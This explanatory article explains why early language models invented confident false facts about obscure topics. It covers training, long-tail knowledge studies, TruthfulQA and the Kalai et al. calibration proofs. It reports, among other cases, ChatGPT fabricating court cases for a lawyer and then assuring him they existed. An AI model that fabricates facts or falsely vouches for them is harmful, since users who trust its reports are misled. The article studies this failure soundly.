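# Why early language models invented confident answers on unfamiliar topics, and how further training changed the problem

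## What did early chatbots do when asked about things they did not know?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. A chatbot is such a model with further training to hold a conversation. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Within a few days, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, more than a million people had tried it on every kind of question. Its answers were usually good on subjects that had been written about extensively. When little had been written about a subject, a person might have said "I don't know", but the chatbot often gave an answer that was specific, well phrased and false, such as a wrong birth date, an invented title for a scientific paper or a court ruling that did not exist.

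People usually call such an answer a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Developers knew about the problem before ChatGPT existed. Much of the explanation lies in how companies build these systems and how the finished systems produce answers.

### From raw text to chatbot

The first stage of training, called pretraining, starts with a corpus, a very large body of writing that may include web pages, books, articles and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model, which starts as a huge set of random numbers, receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the predictions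 become very good, and the result is called a base model.

A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as an exam paper would. It needs post-training to become an assistant, a process OpenAI (2022) described in the post that introduced ChatGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to copy the assistant's part. The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Trainers ranked several replies to the same message by quality, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict the rankings, and a training algorithm pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI repeated this cycle several times.

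The finished chatbot still writes the way the base model did. It takes the conversation so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one of the more likely ones with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It looks nothing up unless its makers have connected it to a search engine or a database. It can write "I don't know", but it selects those tokens by the same process, based on how probable they are compared with the alternatives.

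If a user asks a language model for Albert Einstein's birthday, nearly all the probability should fall on 14 March, a date that countless biographies repeat. If the user asks for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist, the model is just as likely to produce a date, but no particular date stands out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports three attempts at the Kalai question by DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong, even though the prompt had asked for a date only if the model knew it. A correct reply about Einstein in the same format would be "14-03", which looks no more reliable than the wrong answers. The Einstein example is an illustration and the Kalai trial dates from May 2025, so neither is a record of an early chatbot, but the records from 2022 and 2023 show the same contrast between familiar and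 unfamiliar subjects.

### Inventing, contradicting and declining

The three birthdays given for Kalai are fabrications, which are hallucinations where the model invents something specific, such as a date, a person, a court case or a reference. A model can also give a false answer by repeating a popular misconception. It learned the misconception from people who believed it, and tends to give the same wrong answer every time.

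"Hallucination" often also refers to cases where a model contradicts a document it was given. For example, a user might paste in a contract with a delivery date of 3 May and get a summary that says 5 May. Researchers used the word in this sense first. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* cites the common definition, "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and notes that the term has since spread to many other failures. Anyone with the contract can catch the wrong delivery date, but catching an invented birthday takes knowledge from outside the conversation. The early pattern concerns invented facts in closed-book answers, which draw only on what the model learned in training.

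Early ChatGPT sometimes abstained instead of inventing an answer, but inconsistently. Abstaining means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as distinct from refusing a dangerous request. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could reply that it did not know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was slightly rephrased.

When chatbots can decline to answer, the one with fewer right answers can also have the lower error rate, which is the share of all questions answered wrongly. Suppose one chatbot answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its error rate is 40%. Another answers only 65 of them, gets 55 right and declines the other 35, so its error rate is 10%. Neither the error rate nor the share of right answers measures how easily a reader can spot the wrong ones.

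Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of weather forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of such days. Likewise, answers that a calibrated model holds with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Good calibration does not help the reader much if the model doesn't state its confidence. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 30% but announces "no rain tomorrow" will mislead people on three days in ten.

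### The quarrel over the name

Few who study the problem are happy with the word "hallucination", because it implies perception, which language models lack. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) proposed "confabulation" as a more exact metaphor. It is the clinical term for confidently filling gaps in memory with false stories. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argued for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for its truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replied that models can bullshit but need not if they have suitable guardrails. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, rejected all three words as metaphors that explain nothing about factual errors.

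"Confabulation" has more than one meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a rerun with a different random seed may change them. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the word for errors that persist whatever one changes at the time of answering, which seems to exclude the sotorasib case. "Hallucination" is no more accurate, but it has become the usual term. Whichever word is used, Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that the same procedure produces a chatbot's true and false statements.

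### Galactica, ChatGPT and the invented court cases

Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a model called Galactica with a public demonstration website. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented it in their paper *Galactica* as a possible successor to the search engine for science. They trained it on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers, and chose the sources for quality instead of collecting text indiscriminately from the open web. They put special markers around each citation so the model could learn to predict which paper a passage should cite. They acknowledged that a model that stores knowledge in its internal numbers, and not in documents, may blend pieces of information together, which they called hallucination.

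Meta's demonstration lasted about three days. Scientists who tried it found well-written but incorrect summaries, and citations that credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* quoted Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, on the output he had seen: "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." On 17 November Meta announced that it had "paused the demo for now", and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have some fun by casually misusing it. The model itself remained open to researchers.

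Black's remark covers only the examples he tried, and people looking for failures find more of them than ordinary users do. The developers' own account is stronger evidence. *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the model card (fact sheet) that Meta AI released with Galactica, describes the model as often prone to hallucination, "especially for less popular and less cited scientific concepts", and adds that a high-quality academic corpus did not prevent this. Early chatbots followed the same pattern, inventing more when less had been written about a subject. Galactica's failures also show that poor-quality internet text is not the only reason chatbots invent things.

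OpenAI launched ChatGPT thirteen days after Meta's retreat. The first limitation it listed was that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and it gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check replies against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the sample answers reflected what the human trainer knew. All three reasons concern post-training, so OpenAI was in effect conceding that the methods it had used to make the chatbot helpful were poorly suited to making it admit ignorance.

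Early in 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for legal research. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca replied that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, and Schwartz needed legal authority for the argument that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit. He had always practised in state courts and did not know this area of federal law. He had little access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he tried ChatGPT, believing it was "a super search engine".

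Castel (2023), the federal judge in the case, described what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first asked the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. It made general remarks about the law and stated the conclusion he wanted, without citing a case. He then asked for case law, "specific holdings" and "more cases", and in Castel's words "the chatbot complied by making them up". Six of the decisions that Schwartz's side submitted to the court did not exist.

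One of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real appeals judges, though one of them sat on a different court. Its docket number and its citation in the law reports each belonged to another case. It began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint by another man who had been denied boarding. Several of the precedents it cited were also invented. One, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, shared its name with a real 1996 Supreme Court decision on a different point of law, but carried the date and citation of a 2008 appeals ruling that never happened. This closely resembles the blending that Taylor and colleagues had described. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish", but the captions, judges' names and lawyerly prose had convinced a litigator with some thirty years' experience.

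Avianca's lawyers reported in March that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz had also searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but supposed that it might be unpublished. When he eventually asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague who had signed the papers, and their firm. He punished them for bad faith, above all for standing by the cases after others had questioned them, and had no objection in principle to lawyers using a reliable AI tool.

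The affair is a single conversation in which Schwartz asked only for cases supporting his side, so it can't be used to estimate how often chatbots fabricated answers. Avianca maintained that he had cited no existing authority on the point, and a good answer would have been "I don't know of any." The conversation does show that the chatbot could invent a series of details, each supporting the last, and then affirm that they were real when asked.

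Galactica and ChatGPT both produced references to works that do not exist. Meta had trained Galactica to predict text, with some sample tasks mixed into the corpus, and had used no RLHF. ChatGPT had gone through both stages of post-training. Human ratings therefore cannot be the only cause of invented references, and in 2022 they had not eliminated the problem either.

Still, post-training did change some answers. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT compared two responses to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, a sibling model made by nearly the same methods, wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT first pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described an explicitly imaginary visit. But OpenAI chose the example, and Columbus is famous, so it doesn't show how the same training affected answers to questions like the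 one about Kalai's birthday. Why did models that had learned from so much accurate writing answer well about famous subjects but invent facts about obscure ones? And did further training make the inventions rarer, make "I don't know" more common, or just make the false answers more convincing?

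## Why were answers accurate on some topics and invented on others?

An early model's accuracy on a factual question depended largely on how often the fact appeared in its training text. Some facts appear far more often than others. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a research corpus of 3.6 billion tokens that mentions 7.3 million entities (people, places, works and other named things). About 13,000 of them have more than 1,000 hyperlinks each in the corpus, while almost a million have exactly one. Researchers call the few much-discussed subjects the head and the many rarely mentioned ones the long tail.

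### Counting the documents behind an answer

Training corpora are too large for anyone to read and count how often they state a given fact, so Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software that recognises named entities. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They processed 2.1 terabytes of text this way, including the training corpora of two families of open models, and took their questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

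The count is rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, accuracy followed the count closely. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of questions correctly when the count was roughly ten and more than 55% when it was 10,000.

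Accuracy depended on how often the subject and answer appeared together. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer predicted accuracy, so a model could still get obscure facts about a famous person wrong. The wording of the name may also matter. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B, another open model, was more accurate when a question used a form of the name common in the training text.

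Questions about rare facts were easy enough to answer from a page, but models failed when they had to answer them from memory. Kandpal and colleagues checked whether these questions were simply harder by looking at how well people had answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models showed roughly the same trend when given the right paragraph.

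To test for cause and effect, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to any of them (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did significantly worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original collection. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for part of the decline. The rest is hard to explain unless the deleted documents had supplied the answers.

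Kandpal and colleagues expected larger models alone to do little to close the gap, because matching people would take an enormous model. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B. The paper's introduction gives a smaller figure, 10<sup>15</sup>. Both figures are too far beyond the models tested to be much use as forecasts. The researchers also expected little from adding more text, because largely the same facts were common or rare in all five corpora they examined, even though the corpora were collected separately.

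### Popular subjects and obscure ones

OpenAI had not published the training text of GPT-3, the model family ChatGPT descends from, so outsiders could not count how many of its documents mentioned a given subject. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article as a substitute. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by fitting entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into templates. For example, an entry linking a film to its director becomes a question about who directed it. The questions cover 16 kinds of fact and subjects ranging from famous to almost unknown.

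The largest GPT-3 model in the test answered 35% of PopQA questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it answered 19% correctly, hardly better than GPT-Neo models with 6 billion parameters (15%) and 20 billion (16%). Increasing model size improved accuracy almost only on popular subjects.

Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did steadily better even on rare facts, which seems to conflict with this result. Mallen and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions. Older collections such as Natural Questions mostly concern well-known subjects, so a fact that counts as rare there may be fairly prominent by the standards of PopQA. Both groups concluded that no model likely to be built soon would be accurate on many of the rarest facts.

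Unlike those two studies, *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separated wrong answers from admissions of ignorance, by telling models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident. Its 18,171 questions cover films, books, academic research and general knowledge. For each type of entity, the researchers ranked the entries by popularity and divided them into a head, a middle ("torso") and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. As a result, the head contains only 767 film and television titles, while the tail contains 7.5 million.

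| Model and group | Right | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2 (70B), head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 (70B), torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (70B), tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

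Both models got fewer questions right as the subjects became more obscure. GPT-4's error rate still fell, because it replied "unsure" much more often. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, abstained about equally often in all three groups, so its error rate rose. When GPT-4 answered a question from the most obscure group, it was wrong nearly half the time. The prompt invited both models to abstain and included an example, so they probably gave wrong answers more often in ordinary use.

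### The tail in newer models

For several years, Bojie Li of Pine AI has asked new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest that a student group runs at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest. Li followed this up in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) by asking 201 models questions at seven levels of obscurity. At the sixth level, GPT-5 got 43.9% right and the later GPT-5.5 got 67.4%. At the seventh, the best models got only 22–28% right, partly through lucky guesses.

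Li set the levels partly by which models could answer the questions, so some of the decline from level to level is built in. Comparing models of different sizes is more informative. Among open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score, while newer models scored almost no higher than older ones of the same size. Li's explanation is that a model can solve a reasoning problem by a general method but has to store a fact such as the founding year of a particular museum.

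Size and frequency also work together. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some of the topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. Software then checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against catalogues. The following formula fitted the results:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

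Here P is the number of parameters and S is the number of publications on the topic, which stands in for how much the training text contained about it. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Because the formula adds the two logarithms, a larger model can make up for fewer publications, and vice versa. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families.

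The researchers propose that this happens because a model holds more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. Repeating a fact strengthens its trace, and adding parameters reduces the interference. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

So far, a wrong answer has counted as a sign that the model never stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested that assumption on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first showed each model the article's text up to where the fact appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply it. They then asked about the same fact without the article, in different wordings and in both directions (for example, where a band played its first show, and which band played its first show there).

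Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. But without the article, it could recall only 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. When it could write out its reasoning before answering, recall improved by 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

So a recent model may fail on an obscure question even though the answer is stored in its parameters. Smaller models more often lack the fact. The smallest version of Google's Gemma3, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. These facts came from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly train on, so models probably store them more often than facts found elsewhere. Many facts people ask about, such as a computer scientist's birthday, may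 appear on only one personal web page or nowhere.

### What thousands of biographies teach

A model's answer to an obscure question looks much like its answer to an easy one because the model learns the form of a text from every example of its kind, but learns the content only from the few examples that contain it. Thousands of biographies show that a birth date follows the name, that education comes before career, and that a botanist usually has a university and a book. A particular botanist's birth date may appear in the training data only once or not at all. A fact that appears exactly once is called a singleton, and singletons are central to a mathematical argument about why models make errors.

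In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) saw the two kinds of learning happen at different times. They trained small models on biographies of imaginary people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. The models first learned what kind of value goes with each attribute and how common each value was, without connecting any of them to a person. Progress then stopped for a while, and for longer when there were more people to learn about. The models began to learn who was born where only after this pause.

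When the models began to learn facts about the people in their training data, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in it. They were less confident about the unfamiliar people, so their confidence still partly distinguished the two groups.

Suppose that a user asks an early chatbot about a botanist called Halina Wierzbnik, whose name appears once in its training text, in a list of members of a learned society. It might reply as follows, with the particulars in italics:

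> Halina Wierzbnik (*7 August 1891* – *9 November 1967*) was a *Polish* botanist known for her work on *alpine mosses*. Born in *Kraków*, she studied at the *Jagiellonian University* and received her doctorate in *1919*. Her best-known book, *Mosses of the Tatra Mountains*, appeared in *1934*.

Her name and profession come from the question, and everything else in ordinary type follows a common pattern. Some of the italic parts are also partly based on patterns. The surname makes "Polish" a likely guess, and Kraków and its old university are common details for a Polish scholar. Mallen and colleagues saw the same effect in PopQA, where models did well on questions about a subject's country however obscure the subject was, apparently by using clues in the name.

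The dates are also plausible together, since many scholars take a doctorate in their late twenties and publish in their early forties, as she does here. But only a text about her could supply the exact dates, the mosses and the book, and the corpus contained no such text. The model fills in these details with values that suit the surrounding words, and the answer doesn't show which parts come from what it learned about Wierzbnik (her name) and which from what it learned about botanists. A reader who already knew her work would notice the invented details at once.

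Early chatbots made much the same kind of error when they wrote biographies. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, split each reply into single statements (about 35 per biography) and had people check them against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of the statements overall, but about 80% for the people mentioned most often and 16% for those mentioned least often. These percentages exclude the 14% of requests that ChatGPT declined.

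Accuracy also fell as a biography went on. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies tend to open with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake leads to later ones. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that biographies by Llama 3.1 70B, a later open model from Meta, were still much less precise for little-known people.

A model asked about an obscure subject can answer with a fact about a similar, better-known one. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer in their data was Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a more famous novel with the same title. In such cases, the model may rank the right answer far below its first choice. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined PopQA questions that two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B, had answered wrongly with at least 95% confidence.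 The researchers ranked every token that could have started the answer by its probability. The true answer's first token had a median rank of 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen, so picking the second or third choice would seldom have helped.

### When the common answer is false

Heavy coverage of a topic in the training data improves accuracy only if the coverage is mostly right. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and superstition, that some people would get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model tested, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access.

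Larger models generally gave less truthful answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the 175-billion version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call a repeated misconception like this an imitative falsehood, and training on more text of the same kind would only reinforce it.

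Two features of the test exaggerate the result. "No comment" counted as truthful, so small models scored higher by giving vague or empty answers, and only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. The researchers had also tested about half of the questions on GPT-3 and removed those it reliably got right, so the 58% figure doesn't show how well it would do on ordinary questions. But when they asked plain trivia questions in the same format, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. This supports the view that the misconceptions caused the reversal, rather than the style of the questions.

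The reversal has not lasted, though *HalluLens* (2025) still reports a score of only 60% for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice version of the test. That version was flawed, because a few simple rules could score 79.6% without using the questions, according to *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025). *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) replaced it with a version that offers one true and one false answer.

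They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on the new version. They also noted that larger models no longer did worse, even before post-training, and that post-training seemed to improve results substantially further. Scores on the new version also call for caution. *judging by the cover*, a University of Utah web page, describes a program that picks the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using only superficial features such as length and negation, again without the question.

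## Why does a model trained on true text still invent facts?

Removing false text, such as superstitions about broken mirrors, from the training corpus would not be enough to stop a model from inventing facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved that learning to predict text pushes a base model towards inventing certain facts even when every sentence it learns from is true. They published the proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, April 2026). An earlier version is in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the source of the three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, a co-author. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech.

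### A dissertation and an acronym

In May 2025 the four authors asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). None searched the web. ChatGPT named the right university but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year as 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", at Harvard in 2005. Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", at MIT in 2007. All three answers are plausible for a dissertation in Kalai's field.

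The Nature paper adds a test from November 2025 that asked "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and Claude's answer does not fit the letters.

These examples were chosen because the answers were wrong, and the chatbots had all been through post-training, so they illustrate the behaviour but don't test the proof, which is about base models.

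### Telling true statements from false ones

The proof compares writing with a task that looks easier, in which a program marks each plausible statement in a long list as valid or invalid. Half are true statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random. Kalai and colleagues call this the "Is it valid?" problem. A program can easily learn to recognise misspellings, such as "Greatings" for "Greetings", because spelling follows patterns. No pattern connects a person's name to their date of birth, so a program can't tell true birthdays from false ones unless it has already come across them.

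Any language model can serve as the sorting program, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. The model marks a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, which is what each error would get if the model divided all its probability equally among the errors. Theorem 1 of the Nature paper then relates sorting to writing:

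err ≥ 2 × err<sub>IIV</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error when it generates a statement.
- err<sub>IIV</sub> is the share of the list that the model sorts wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small for most facts. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements from above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in real text.

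The proof deals separately with the two ways of sorting a statement wrongly. One is accepting a falsehood. The |E| falsehoods share half of the list equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model accepts a falsehood only if its probability of writing that falsehood is above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the falsehood's share of the list.

The model may also reject a truth. Suppose the truths it rejects make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the list. A calibrated model gives the same total probability, 20%, to the statements below its cut-off. True statements can receive at most |V|/|E| of this, which is very little, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to falsehoods. A model that wrongly rejects 10% of the list will therefore write falsehoods nearly 20% of the time, so generating true text is in this sense at least as hard as recognising it.

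### Estimating what the training text left out

The theorem gives a number only if we know how many facts were missing from the model's training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. This is because any of the 1,000 records could equally well have come last. The last bird would have been a new species only if its species appeared nowhere else in the notebook, which is true of 50 records in 1,000.

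*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied this to language models. The share of training facts that appear only once estimates the share of facts missing from the training text, and a calibrated model invents facts at about that rate. One example in the paper is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes will be made up. The 2023 proof did not cover questions or abstentions, but the newer proof covers both.

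A training set might contain 1,000 birthday statements, 200 about people mentioned only once and 800 about 100 well-known people mentioned eight times each. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people missing from the 1,000. If users ask a base model 1,000 birthday questions in the same proportions, about 800 will concern people whose birthdays it has learned, and an ideal model will answer these correctly. For the other 200, it has learned only that people have birthdays, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365, picks one, and is wrong about 199 times.

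An ideal model would remember the birthdays of the 200 people who appeared once, because they were in the training text. It gets wrong the people whose birthdays were missing, and the singletons only indicate how many of those there are. A real model often fails to retain a fact it has seen once, so it will usually make more errors than an ideal one.

The paper's version of the theorem for questions has the same form. Each birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. A date with a probability of 1/365 falls just below it, so the model rejects the missing people's true birthdays along with the false ones. The table applies the theorem to this model and to three others that never make an error.

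| Model | Actual error rate | 2 × err<sub>IIV</sub> | δ | Lowest error rate the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, guesses the missing 20% | 19.9% | 20% | 0 | 19.5% |
| Answers the 80% it has learned, abstains on the rest | 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Has learned every birthday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two abstaining models avoid errors because they are badly calibrated. They often or always reply "I don't know", while real text in this example always gives a date. The last model is both calibrated and free of errors, but no finite sample of this kind of text would contain all the birthdays it needs.

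For facts that follow no pattern, Theorem 3 gives the result directly in terms of the singleton rate, sr. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and min|E<sub>c</sub>| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term containing N allows for an unlucky sample. For 1,000 statements it is about 2.4, more than any possible error rate, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a sample as small as the one above. For a billion statements it shrinks to 0.005. If 20% of those statements were singletons, a calibrated model would have an error rate of at least 19%. The paper also describes a calibrated model that would have an error rate of at most about 20%, so the bound can hardly be improved.

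### Why training produces calibration

All this matters only if base models are calibrated. Pretraining minimises a model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over real text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to text that people wrote.

Suppose 70% of the statements a model writes are above its cut-off, compared with only 60% of those in real text. Scaling the probabilities of all these statements down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes under this scaling at a rate of exactly δ, here 0.1. As long as δ is not zero, training can still improve the model by this simple adjustment, so a well-trained model should end up with a small δ if it is flexible enough to make the adjustment. As evidence that real models do make it, Kalai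 and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose base version was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam. Kalai and Vempala caution that choosing between four options is not the same as generating facts.

A small δ is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero and still nearly always be wrong. A calibrated model isn't systematically too confident or too cautious, but it can still lack the facts.

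A model that always abstains never makes an error, but it is the worst possible predictor of text. It gives zero probability to everything except "I don't know", so its loss on any other text is −log 0, which is infinite. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) work through this case in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT. They find that the miscalibration term almost cancels the rest of the bound, much as in the table. Pretraining would immediately move such a model away from always abstaining.

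Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem either. The theorem already covers text that contains many such answers. A base model learns to say "I don't know" about as often as the writers did, and on the same kinds of question. For example, people who write obituaries know the date of birth, so the model learns that obituaries contain one.

Good predictions can also produce false statements when a model uses them to write. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" in a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch. Both suggestions are useful because the person typing knows what Wilkins ate and can choose the right one. When a chatbot uses the same probabilities to write the sentence by itself, nobody corrects a wrong guess.

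### Invented references

The theory doesn't explain why early chatbots invented references, which was one of their best-known failures. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, publishers and indexes list them again, and other authors cite them, so few references should appear only once in the training data.

Kalai and Vempala noticed this in 2023 and suggested that the models lacked capacity, since their parameters have to encode a great deal besides article titles. The Nature paper similarly attributes it to poor representation: a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text. Theorem 1 covers this case too, because a model that represents something badly will also sort it badly. The paper's example is the trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind"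 and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence is too far back. If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

A modern example is counting letters. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

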